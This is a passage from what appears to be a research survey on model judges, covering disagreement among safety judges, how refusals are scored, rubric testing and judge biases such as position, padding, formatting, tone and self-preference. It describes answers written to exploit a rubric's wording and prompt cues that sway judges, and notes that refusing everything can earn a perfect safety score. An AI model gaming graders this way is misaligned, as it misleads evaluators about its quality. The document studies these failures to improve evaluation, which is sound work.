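| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the response safe? | −0.04 (74%) | 0.60 (92%) |
| Does the model refuse? | 0.40 (99.8%) | 0.90 (95%) |
| Is the response helpful? | 0.19 (90%) | 0.78 (90%) |
| Does it contain warnings? | 0.13 (82%) | 0.52 (81%) |

The judges agreed on whether advice was safe no more often than chance would predict. Claude Haiku 4.5 was unusual in calling most of these answers unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give advice in regulated fields. Much of the disagreement may come from this judge. If five judges always said "safe" and a sixth said "unsafe" four times out of five, pairs of judges would agree 73% of the time, which is almost exactly the observed figure.

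Haiku was in effect applying policy 1 from the medication example, while the others were closer to policy 2. The question "Is the response safe?" doesn't determine which policy is right. The study has no human labels, and these would help only if the labellers had followed a stated policy.

Judges can also disagree when they share a policy. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, pairs of judges given identical items agreed on 63% to 88% of them.

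A brief definition of harm leaves many cases open. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge six systems' answers to 400 harmful requests, using 12 different judge prompts. All 12 defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful still ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the prompt.

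The average rate across the six systems moved by about 12 points between prompts. Copyright requests made up a quarter of the test but accounted for roughly 10 of those points. The shared definition suits instructions for a crime better than copied or paraphrased lyrics, where the answer itself may be the violation. A policy that stated how much copyrighted text an answer may reproduce might therefore remove much of the variation, although Zhang didn't test this.

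Zhang also divided the 12 prompts among three judge models, and the average kappa between configurations fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Sonnet was stricter than GLM-5 when both used the same prompts. GLM-5 called 14.2% of answers harmful, while Sonnet's published rates for those prompts in the main experiment average 17.0%. In the divided setup, Sonnet had different prompts and called only 7.9% of answers harmful, so comparing the two models' rates there would wrongly suggest that GLM-5 was stricter.

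### Refusals and partial refusals

Whether a refusal is correct depends on whether the request was acceptable, and judges disagree about that too. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Llama 3.3 70B classed 81% of the requests for advice and decisions as safe, while Gemma 3 27B classed 13% as safe and put 59% in a middle category, "dual-use". An organisation that used Llama's labels would count many more refusals as unnecessary than one that used Gemma's.

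Some safety measures don't penalise refusals. OpenAI's "not_unsafe" score checks only that an answer contains nothing unsafe under the relevant OpenAI policy. A system that refused every request could get a perfect score, so this measure needs a separate count of unnecessary refusals.

Other policies treat some refusals as harmful. Under the 2023 Llama Guard guidelines, if a user expressed an intention to harm themselves, any response without links to health resources was inappropriate, "even if entirely supportive". Read literally, this rule also covers a plain refusal. Llama Guard 4's self-harm category covers only responses that enable, encourage or endorse self-harm, so a plain refusal would now pass.

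Partial refusals are harder to score. Suppose a system withholds the paracetamol dose but explains the side effects and tells the user where to find the dose. A judge that has to mark the response as either a refusal or not a refusal could reasonably choose either. Marking refusal, safety, helpfulness and warnings separately, as the six-judge study did, preserves more information. The policy still has to state whether withholding part of an answer counts as a refusal, and whether the remaining help earns credit.

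Separate marks don't prevent judging errors. The researchers read a sample of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts and found that it often overlooked missing warnings. In one case it marked an English answer safe but its Hindi translation unsafe for lacking a warning, although neither had one. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* describes a judge that repeatedly labelled an agent's correct refusal of an illegal request as unsafe. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, by the AAIMES Network, the international network of government evaluators, warns that model judges can systematically miscount refusals.

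### Combining helpfulness and harmlessness

An organisation that wants one winner per item has to decide how much harmlessness counts relative to helpfulness. In another invented example, a judge gives system A's paracetamol answer 9 out of 10 for helpfulness and 6 for harmlessness. System B's refusal gets 3 and 10.

| Rule | System A | System B | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 7.5 | 6.5 | A |
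| Harmlessness counts double | 7.0 | 7.7 | B |
| Harmlessness must reach 5, then helpfulness decides | 9 | 3 | A |
| Harmlessness must reach 7, then helpfulness decides | Fails | 3 | B |

If a judge combines helpfulness and safety scores using weights, a very helpful answer can make up for some harm. A minimum safety score prevents this, but the result then depends heavily on where the organisation sets the minimum. A judge that picks the "better" answer also trades helpfulness against safety, but without stating it. Publishing both scores lets readers apply their own rule.

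### PReMISE: testing a rubric as a measuring instrument

Roy and colleagues at Amazon treat a rubric as the specification of a measurement, and they consider a judge model with two different rubrics to be two different evaluators. One of their example rubrics asks for answers that are "helpful, factual, and clear". A judge using it might give a high score to a fluent answer that promises a 60-day return period, even though the shop allows only 30 days for electronics. The remedy is to edit the rubric until the judge catches such answers.

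Their framework, PReMISE, generates rubrics from human preferences and tests any rubric on four axes:

| Axis | Question | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Structural adequacy | Are the criteria well written? | Three models check each criterion for five properties, such as measuring only one thing |
| Reliability | Do the scores stay the same? | Compare different judge models, repeated runs and paraphrased rubrics |
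| Preference fit | Does the rubric capture what people prefer? | Use it to predict human choices on new pairs of answers |
| Adversarial robustness | Can a bad answer score well? | A model writes answers that exploit the wording of a criterion but violate its purpose |

The last test produces a "verified fool rate", the share of such answers that score at least 7 out of 10 and that a second model, which doesn't see the score, confirms as exploits.

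Roy and colleagues compared their rubrics with those from five earlier methods, using four sets of human preferences. One of these methods, Inverse CAI, condenses people's choices into a few principles. Another, AgentEval, starts from a description of the task.

| Source of the rubric | Agreement between judges (alpha) | Verified fool rate | Human choices predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentEval | 0.58 | 33% | 68.2% |
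| Inverse CAI | 0.56 | 52% | 67.5% |
| PReMISE, before repair | 0.53 | 46% | 65.0% |
| AutoRule | 0.51 | 50% | 68.2% |
| CritiQ | 0.36 | 44% | 68.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.32 | 30% | 68.7% |

Agreement between judges was a poor guide to validity, meaning whether the scores measure what they should. Inverse CAI had nearly the highest agreement but was the easiest to exploit. Auto-Rubric had the lowest agreement, yet it was the hardest to exploit and predicted human choices best. AgentEval had the highest agreement and was rarely fooled, so low agreement isn't a reliable sign of validity either.

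The researchers then repaired their own rubric by adding clauses, such as a maximum score for answers with a particular fault. They kept an edit only if it reduced the fool rate without lowering agreement too much. The fool rate fell from 46.4% to 36.0% and agreement hardly changed, but the rubric predicted human choices no better than before. A different repair, which removed criteria that didn't favour the answers people preferred, raised the rubric's accuracy in predicting human choices from 65.0% to 68.6%.

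The fool rates are approximate, since a majority of three human checkers confirmed only 72.7% of the exploits that the verifying model reported. A rubric's benefits also depend on the judge. With the smaller model Qwen3-32B, the rubric selected for preference fit did worse than no rubric.

To validate a safety judge, an organisation needs labels from people who applied the same policy, including its rules on refusals. Preference fit is the wrong test of validity for a safety policy. Users may well prefer the answer that states the paracetamol dose, but it is still harmful under policy 1. Roy and colleagues themselves exclude rubrics for safety limits that should override preferences.

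### Which policy details a reader needs

| Detail | What to publish |
| --- | --- |
| Text | The full rules and examples as the judge received them, or the labellers' guidelines for a trained classifier |
| Version | A version number or date, and any changes during the test |
| Categories | Which harms count, which are excluded, and the results for each |
| Severity scale | The levels and the cut-off between safe and unsafe |
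| Precedence | Which rule wins in a conflict, whether exceptions override rules, and how harmlessness combines with helpfulness |
| Refusals | How the judge scores full, partial and unnecessary refusals |

The policy version matters because organisations revise their policies. OpenAI often starts with stricter policies when it launches a model and adjusts them later. When it tested gpt-oss-safeguard on a dataset it had labelled in 2022, it had to adapt one of its policies because the rules had changed since then.

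The severity scale matters because many classifiers return more than a yes or no. Qwen3Guard (Qwen, 2025) reports risk levels as well as categories. A PolicyLM score of 0.6 is a violation if the cut-off is 0.5 but not if it is 0.7.

Readers also need these details to compare results from different reports. Meta leaves competing classifiers out of its Llama Guard 4 results because it considers their different policies an obstacle to direct comparison. Inan and colleagues point out that even policies with the same categories could have different thresholds. An organisation can make its results easier to compare by judging a sample of answers under a stricter and a more lenient policy and reporting both sets of results.

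It is practical to publish a policy in usable form. OpenAI released safety policies formatted as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). An organisation may need to withhold examples that would help attackers, but it can still publish the categories, the cut-offs and how it treats refusals.

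## Which features of an answer bias model judges?

A judge is biased if its verdict depends on something that shouldn't matter, such as which answer comes first. Position bias, the best-known kind, has nearly disappeared in the language models of 2026. But these models still judge against a better answer when it has an emotional tone, cites a source or contains padding, and judges from 2025 strongly preferred formatted text. A bias changes a ranking mainly when the ranked systems differ in the feature that triggers it. If all of them pad their answers equally, most of the effect cancels out.

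### Measuring a bias

To measure a bias, researchers change one irrelevant feature, ask the judge again and count the verdicts that change. As with prompt rewrites, the changes that occur on a plain repeat have to be subtracted, so Lukassen and colleagues sent every original prompt twice and calculated the excess:

E = CR − RR

The consistency rate (CR) is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the judge is given the same prompt again. The robustness rate (RR) is the share that stay the same after the feature changes.

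Subtracting the share of verdicts a judge changes on a plain repeat can reverse a comparison between judges. In one test, a note stated the social identity of one of the two AI assistants. Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 11% of its verdicts when the note was added, and the typed decision model Kev 4B changed 9%. On a plain repeat, Haiku changed 9% and Kev changed none. The excess is therefore 2 percentage points for Haiku and 9 for Kev, so Kev looks more biased after the subtraction.

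For inconsistent judges, the excess slightly underestimates the feature's effect. Suppose a judge changes 10 of 100 verdicts by chance, and the feature alone would change 20. Chance reverses about 2 of those 20 changes and changes about 8 of the other 80 verdicts, so 26 verdicts differ from the original. The excess is 26 − 10 = 16 verdicts, which is 4 fewer than the feature alone would change.

With thousands of prompts, even tiny effects are statistically significant. Lukassen and colleagues therefore call an excess a bias only if its whole 95% interval lies above 5 in 100. Of 88 combinations of a typed decision model and a test, 81 had a significant excess, but only 43 met this stricter rule.

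### Fifteen judges on the same prompts

The tests come from CALM, a benchmark of twelve judge biases that Ye and colleagues published in 2025. Lukassen and colleagues used the nine that can also occur in typed decision models, which write no text. They tested two language models from 2024 (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o), five from 2026 (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B) and eight typed decision models (Jev, Kev, Tev1, Solar Decide, D1, Perplexity Decider, Clef and Clef Flash). Each judge compared the answers in 13,251 altered prompts.

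One answer in each pair is labelled as the better one. In the tests of tone, padding and broken reasoning, both answers to a maths or science question are correct, but one is clearer and better organised. The other tests use preferred and rejected answers from public preference datasets, where the label is less certain.

CALM adds padding to the worse answer, and in its examples it adds citations to the worse answer too. Lukassen and colleagues also tested padding and citations separately on the better answer, and added a control note that calls one assistant a software engineer. The table gives the excess per 100 verdicts.

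| What changes | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five language models of 2026 | Eight typed decision models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emotional tone, on either answer | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 | 24 to 39 |
| Citation on the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 | 8 to 38 |
| Citation on the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9 to 32 | 8 to 18 |
| Padding in the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 | 2 to 14 |
| Padding in the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 10 |
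| Order of the answers | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 | 8 to 24 |
| Claimed majority for the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1 to 6 | 3 to 27 |
| Strong model's name on the worse answer | 10 | 6 | 1 to 6 | 2 to 21 |
| Broken reasoning in the better answer | 35 | 1 | 2 to 10 | 1 to 12 |
| Irrelevant detail, such as a love of pasta | 4 | 5 | 1 to 7 | 1 to 6 |
| Social identity | 4 | 3 | 0 to 2 | 2 to 9 |
| Control note | 4 | 4 | −1 to 2 | 2 to 5 |

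Broken reasoning makes the better answer the worse one, so the verdict should change. That row counts the verdicts that wrongly stayed the same.

All five language models of 2026 are biased by tone, a citation on the better answer and padding in the better answer. None meets the rule for bias from order, claimed majorities or model names. Each of the eight typed decision models is biased in three to eight of the twelve tests, and tone and order affect all of these models.

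Newer language models have different biases rather than fewer. Averaged over the twelve tests, the median 2026 model changes 9.7 more verdicts per 100 than expected by chance, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. This average depends on the choice of tests, and CALM did not include two of the three tests in which all five newer models showed bias.

Notes about social identity changed only slightly more verdicts than the control note did. This result doesn't show that the judges treat social groups fairly, because a real answer reveals its author's identity through names, dialect or topic rather than a label.

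### The order of the answers

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o preferred the answer that came first. The order hardly affects the newer language models, although the intervals for Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Haiku 5.5 reach 10 and 9 in 100, so these two may still have a modest bias. Among typed decision models, the excess ranges from 8 for Jev and Perplexity Decider to 24 for Tev1, and five of the eight favour the second answer. Every prompt told the judges to ignore the order, so this instruction is not enough to prevent the bias.

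Lukassen and colleagues can't say why typed decision models react to the order of the answers. The cause could be their training for decisions, the form of the request, the missing explanation or the way the program reads the verdict. Comparing Clef with Qwen3.8-27B, the model it is built on, suggests caution about blaming the training. Clef has an excess of 14 and Qwen has 6, but when the answers changed places, Clef changed 13.9% of its verdicts and Qwen 14.8%. Clef's excess is larger only because Qwen also changes many verdicts at random.

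A study of slightly older judges, *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), seems to contradict the result for GPT-4o. It tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3-70B between April and June 2025. The position bias score was the share of verdicts for the first answer minus the share for the second. It was at most 0.04 for every judge, and Soumik calls the bias negligible.

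The design of that test probably explains the low scores. Soumik showed the judges two identical answers and allowed a tie, so a judge only had to notice that the texts were the same. GPT-4o was less consistent on ordinary pairs from MT-Bench. It declared a tie in 4% of single verdicts, but the share of ties rose to 21% when Soumik presented each pair in both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as ties. Order or chance therefore affected the verdict on about one pair in six.

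Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, show how a test with identical answers can miss a position bias. Dark current is the signal a light sensor gives in darkness, and their equivalent for judges is how often a judge picks a winner when both answers are empty, blank or identical. They then compared answers that made the same points in different words, and checked whether the judge kept choosing the same position or the same answer when the order changed.

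| Judge | Picks a winner between empty, blank or identical answers | Equal answers in different words: picks the same position in both orders | Equal answers in different words: picks the same answer in both orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 97% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 53% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0% | 8% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-14B never picked a winner when the two answers were identical, but when their wording differed, it chose by position in more than half of the pairs. The test used three older open models and artificial answers, so the percentages don't carry over to current judges, but the flaw in the test does. Judges of images can fail in a similar way. In *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026), GPT-5.1 lowered its scores by only a fifth of the possible amount when the question was missing and the image was black.

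Position bias also depends on the judge model's generation and ability. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) had twelve judges, mostly from 2024 and 2025, compare 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, with each pair shown in both orders. It scored each verdict +1 if the judge chose the first answer, −1 if it chose the second and 0 for a tie. The average was +0.48 for the small model Qwen2.5-7B and +0.30 for Llama-3.1-8B, but between −0.07 and +0.01 for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B.

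A judge with a position score near zero can still reverse many verdicts when the answers change places. Qwen3-32B scored −0.01 but kept only 68% of its verdicts, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.00 and kept 87%. Qwen's score was near zero because its reversals went in both directions about equally often. Averaging over languages also hides differences, since the position score was about +0.20 in English, Norwegian and Spanish but below +0.10 in Hindi, Yoruba and French. Language may not be the cause, because the English part had different tasks and older answers. The score also differed between relevance (+0.20) and naturalness (+0.06).

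The generation of the judge model therefore explains the decline within Lukassen and colleagues' tests, where all judges saw the same prompts. It can't explain why GPT-4o looks biased there and unbiased in Soumik's test, unless the two studies used very different versions of GPT-4o. The use of identical answers more likely explains that difference.

### What swapping the order fixes

The usual remedy is to ask the judge about both orders of the answers. With a typed decision model, the organisation can average the two probabilities, which removes the position bias because each answer appears once in each place. This doubles the number of model calls. In the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, averaging changed accuracy by −0.2 to +3.8 points, and only Tev1's gain was clearly larger than chance would explain.

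Soumik tested the swap rule, which turns conflicting verdicts into ties, on two benchmarks as one of nine debiasing strategies for language-model judges. The rule raised agreement with human labels by 0.7 to 4.7 points on 400 pairs from MT-Bench. It lowered the agreement of all five judges by 1.5 to 11.1 points on LLMBar, where each pair contains a clearly better answer and a superficially appealing one.

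The difference comes largely from ties. People declared a tie in 24% of the MT-Bench pairs, while four of the five judges did so in only 3 to 4%. Swapping raised those judges' tie rates to between 13 and 21%, closer to the human rate. LLMBar has a right answer for every pair, so every tie counts as a mistake.

For a win rate, this loss is mostly an artefact of the scoring. Suppose a judge picks the better answer in one order and the worse one in the other. If the judge sees only one order, chosen at random, it is right half the time. If it sees both orders, the result is a tie, which counts as half a win. The expected win rate is the same, but with both orders the result doesn't depend on which order the program chose.

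Soumik's best strategy on MT-Bench combined swapping with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and rubric scores. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement from 58.0% to 69.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%. But on LLMBar it lowered Llama 3.3-70B's agreement from 66.5% to 53.5%. An organisation that adopts a published strategy should test it on answer pairs like its own.

Another option is to tell the judge more firmly to declare a tie when answers differ only in wording. When Usami and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-32B, the judge declared more ties but got no better at telling answers apart. It had picked a winner in 26% of comparisons between equally complete answers, and the stricter instruction reduced this to zero. But when one answer covered one more required point than the other, the judge picked the more complete answer in only 50% of comparisons, down from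 94%, and declared a tie in the rest. If system A always covered one more point than system B, its win rate would fall from 97% to 75%, counting ties as half a win.

### Length and padding

A judge may reward extra words because they make an answer look thorough, or penalize them because they make it look long-winded. Early studies found that judges preferred longer answers. In the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo still does, but the newer models prefer shorter ones. The table shows how often a judge picks the better answer.

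| Judge | No padding | Padding in the worse answer | Padding in the better answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 72% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| Median 2026 language model | 97% | 98% | 85% |
| Median typed decision model | 99% | 99% | 94% |

CALM padded only the worse answer. A judge biased against padding passes this test easily because its bias favors the better answer. The bias causes errors only when the better answer is padded, and in that case the median 2026 model's error rate rises from 3% to 15%.

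Changing the verdict is a bias if the padded answer is still no worse than the other answer, which is poorly organised and unclear. Redundant phrases do make an answer worse, but in that case the judge has given too much weight to a minor fault. The prompt also told the judges not to let length influence them. No people compared the padded pairs, however, so some of the changed verdicts may be right.

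Soumik found that three of five 2025 judges favoured longer answers even when the extra length was filler. The study paired short answers, averaging 64 words, with expanded versions that averaged 178 words and added no new facts. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. When Soumik instead cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, all five judges preferred the complete version in at least 88% of cases, so they could all recognise missing content.

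Mikhailov and colleagues used ordinary answers and compared the judges with people. Their judges picked the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and people in 60.2%, an average gap of 4.7 points. For overall quality, the gap was close to zero when the lengths differed by less than a quarter, and 9.1 points when one answer was at least twice as long. Among the criteria, the gap was largest for naturalness and smallest for relevance.

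The gap also varied by language. It was 7.5 to 8.9 points in English, Norwegian, Spanish and Urdu. In Hindi and Yoruba, the judges picked the longer answer slightly less often than people did, but this difference disappeared when the researchers left out three judges with many unreadable verdicts.

These studies disagree partly because they tested different models. On identical prompts, GPT-3.5 Turbo favors padding, while the 2026 models mark it down. GPT-4o is close to neutral in both studies that tested it, which suggests that the two tests measure something similar. Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for long answers and Gemini 3.8 Flash's dislike of padding are harder to compare, because the newer model was told to ignore length and Soumik's basic prompt was minimal. In the study by Mikhailov and colleagues, length and content varied together, so a preference for the longer answer may partly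 be a preference for more information.

### Correcting for length

The simplest remedy is to instruct the judge to ignore length. Lukassen and colleagues gave every judge they tested this instruction, but the 2026 language models still penalized padding. The study had no run without the instruction, so its benefit is unknown.

Other changes to the prompt can worsen bias. When Soumik asked GPT-4o for step-by-step reasoning, its length score rose from −0.04 to +0.26, and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from −0.12 to +0.06. The same change improved Claude's agreement with people by 7 points, so a prompt that makes a judge better overall can also introduce a new bias.

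A statistical correction leaves the judge alone and adjusts the result afterwards. Dubois and colleagues introduced it for AlpacaEval in 2024 as the length-controlled win rate. A regression predicts each verdict from the systems and from the difference in length between their answers. The organisation then uses it to estimate the win rate at equal length. In a simplified form:

log-odds that A wins = s + b × d

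The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to its chance of losing. The length difference is d, and b measures how strongly it affects the verdict. A's advantage apart from length is s, so the adjusted win rate is 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

In an invented example, a judge compares A and B 1,000 times. A's answer is longer in 800 comparisons, and A wins 65% of them. B's is longer in the other 200, and A wins 40% of those. A's raw win rate is 60%. For simplicity, d is +1 when A's answer is longer and −1 when B's is. The two percentages correspond to log-odds of 0.62 and −0.41, which give s = 0.11 and b = 0.51. The adjusted win rate is 53%, so under this regression, most of A's lead comes from length.

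That conclusion may be wrong. If A's longer answers win because they include steps that the user needs, the correction discounts a real difference in quality. In Soumik's shortened answers, the longer version was better by design. The regression finds only that longer answers win more often, not why, so it would treat the judges' correct preference for the longer version as an effect of length.

A single value of b also can't represent a judge that favors complete answers but penalizes padding. The two effects may cancel out, leaving b near zero while both still affect individual verdicts. Comparing the judge with people on the same pairs, as Mikhailov and colleagues did, is safer because it counts only the preference for length that people don't share. But it accepts people's own length bias. A report that uses a length correction should print the raw win rate beside the adjusted one.

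### Formatting

Formatting had the largest effect of the features Soumik tested. The judges compared two versions of the same content, one in Markdown with headings, lists and bold type, and one in plain prose. Soumik presented each pair in both orders, so position bias can't explain the result. The score is the share of verdicts for Markdown minus the share for prose.

| Judge | All topics | Maths | Coding | Creative writing |
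| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.85 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.85 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.15 | −0.45 |

If two systems always gave the same content, one in Markdown and the other in prose, Claude Sonnet 4's score of 0.68 would imply a win rate of (1 + 0.68) / 2 = 84% for the Markdown system, counting ties as half a win. That lead is larger than most real differences between leading systems.

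Judges may prefer Markdown because structure helps readers, especially with technical content, where the preference is strongest. To test this, Soumik and one other person each compared the same 30 pairs. They chose Markdown in 57% of cases, while four of the five model judges chose it in 73 to 97%. The two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, barely more than chance. This is weak evidence about readers in general, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the model judges exaggerate whatever advantage Markdown has.

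Soumik's conclusion that formatting is the dominant bias covers only formatting, length and position. The study didn't test tone or citations, and Lukassen and colleagues didn't test formatting, so their different lists of the strongest biases don't conflict. The results from Lukassen and colleagues also can't show whether the language models of 2026 still prefer Markdown.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. Soumik recommends converting all answers to the same format before judging, or telling the judge to ignore formatting. Conversion removes the formatting difference entirely, but it can also remove something useful, such as a table that makes a comparison easier to read. The organisation has to decide whether it wants to measure presentation. If it does, human verdicts on formatted answers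 are a better guide than a judge with a score of +0.76. A regression can control for the number of headings and lists as it does for length, with the same risk of removing real differences in quality.

### Emotional tone

Tone had the largest effect in the tests by Lukassen and colleagues. CALM's developers had GPT-4-Turbo rewrite answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone while keeping their length and conclusion. Results barely changed when the worse answer was rewritten this way. When the better answer was rewritten, the median 2026 language model picked it in 30% of cases, down from 97%, and the median typed decision model fell from 99% to 42%. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the smallest drop, from 87% to 71%.

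Some of these verdicts are easy to defend. One angry answer to a school maths question begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?", and a user might well prefer a clumsy but polite answer. The cheerful versions are a better test, because cheerfulness is rarely a serious fault. They still changed many verdicts. When the better answer was cheerful, the median 2026 language model kept its original verdict in 56% of cases, compared with 20 to 25% for the other tones.

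The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, which would be a legitimate reason to mark them down. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict, and others changed almost none. Among the language models, differences between prompts accounted for 90% of the variation in which verdicts changed. Measuring how much of the effect is bias would require human verdicts on the same pairs.

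*Inside the Unfair Judge* proposes a mechanism for bias from tone and several other features. The researchers recorded the internal activations of three open models while the models scored answers from 1 to 10. Each type of superficial change to an answer moved the activations in its own direction. Adding that direction to the activations for an unaltered answer reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it from the activations for an altered answer restored the original score. Random changes of the same size to the activations had about a tenth of the effect.

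The experiment shows that this direction can control the score, but not that the model's biased scores normally come from it. The experiment also requires access to the model's internals, which providers of commercial judges don't usually offer.

Splitting the verdict into separate criteria doesn't stop tone from affecting judgments of accuracy. Lukassen and colleagues asked the typed decision models separately about helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. When an answer was given an emotional tone but kept the same conclusion, the models' probability that it was the more accurate one fell by 25 points on average, nearly as much as for helpfulness.

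Cascades and juries also give little protection against emotional tone. A cascade passes low-confidence verdicts to another judge. This works well for most features, where rewriting changed 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 but only 3% of those above 0.9. But an emotional tone on the better answer changed about half of even the most confident verdicts. A jury helps little because its judges react to the same rewrites. When a tone changed a typed decision model's verdict, it also changed a 2026 language model's verdict in about three of four cases.

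### Cited authority and claimed majorities

A citation can make a claim look well supported, or it can raise doubts if the source looks false. Judges tested with CALM favoured answers with citations. Among the judges tested by Lukassen and colleagues, only GPT-3.5 Turbo still does. The median 2026 language model's accuracy rises from 67% to 89% when the worse answer has a citation, and falls to 31% when the better answer has one. Both changes come from the model marking down the cited answer, so the rise doesn't show that it judges quality better.

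The citations were all invented, however. One answer about the life of a bird ended with a made-up quotation from Nelson Mandela about leaving the nest. It may be right for a judge to score such an answer lower, and an organisation that wants to penalise fabricated sources would want it to. The tests can't show whether the judges also penalise genuine citations, which would disadvantage systems that cite their sources. An organisation could check this before comparing such systems by adding and removing real references in a sample of answers and measuring the excess.

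A sentence in the prompt claiming that most people prefer one answer, such as "90% of people prefer assistant B", can bias a judge, which may treat the claimed consensus as evidence of quality. CoBBLEr, a 2024 benchmark, found signs of bias in about 40% of comparisons across six kinds of cue, including this one.

Claims that a majority favors one answer usually do not change the verdicts of 2026 language models. In one published reply, Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the claim and wrote that popularity does not measure accuracy. Larger claimed majorities had slightly more effect. The median 2026 model kept its verdict in 93% of cases when the claimed majority was 60%, and in 89% when it was 90%. For the typed decision models, the figures were 87% and 80%.

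Turning a language model into a typed decision model can bring this bias back. Qwen3.8-27B has an excess of 6 in 100, while Perplexity Decider and Clef, both built on it, have 26 and 27. Qwen's random changes can't explain a difference this large, though they could explain the difference in position bias between Clef and Qwen. The language models also had to explain their verdicts, which might help them dismiss the claim, but the study can't separate this from the effect of training.

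Model names can also bias judges. When the worse answer was labelled with the name of a strong current model and the better one with the name of an older model, three typed decision models showed a bias, but none of the 2026 language models did. Whether judges favour their own models' answers when no name is visible is a separate question.

Deleting vote counts, ratings and model names before the judge sees the answers completely removes the bias they cause, and loses nothing unless the task itself is about popularity. The bias is harder to remove when an answer's own text contains this information.

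A feature can influence a typed decision model without changing its verdict. In the tests of tone, order, citations on the worse answer and claimed majorities, the median typed decision model kept its verdict but shifted its probability by more than 10 points on 19 to 24% of prompts. An organisation that uses these probabilities as scores should therefore measure the shift in probability as well as the excess. Running all twelve tests cost $0.26 to $3.11 for a typed decision model and about $5 to $111 for a language model, so organisations can afford to repeat them whenever the judge changes.

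## Do model judges favour their own answers and those of related models?

Many model judges rank their own answers higher than other judges do, and many also favour answers from related models. The effect varies widely between judges, and early studies exaggerated it because they counted ordinary judging errors as favouritism.

Suppose an organisation uses GPT-5.4 as its judge. Three relations could distort the result:

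- Self-preference: GPT-5.4 rates its own answer higher than the answer deserves.
- Family preference: GPT-5.4 overrates an answer from another model in OpenAI's GPT line.
- Preference leakage: GPT-5.4 overrates another developer's system because that system learned from answers that GPT-5.4 wrote.

### Why a high score for the judge's own answers proves little

A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote which. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing answers, but the other judges also ranked Opus first on average.

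Ansari and colleagues therefore compare the ranks that different judges give to the same answer:

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

The answer's quality cancels out because both terms refer to the same answer. The table's two columns of average ranks are calculated from the published figures, and rank 1 is best.

| Judge | Win rate of its own answers | Rank it gives them | Rank the other judges give them | Self-preference |
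| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 1.4 | 3.6 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 positions on average. The win rates would not have shown this for the two Qwen models, whose answers usually lost even when Qwen was the judge. However, measuring bias by position can understate it for models that already rank highly. Opus looks only moderately biased, but its score could hardly have been higher, because the other judges placed its answers second on average.

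The comparison also can't show which judge is right, and the study's review by physicians is unfinished. A GPT model may give some quality more weight than the other judges do, and also write answers that have it. It could then prefer its own answers without recognising them, but a GPT judge would still give GPT models an advantage.

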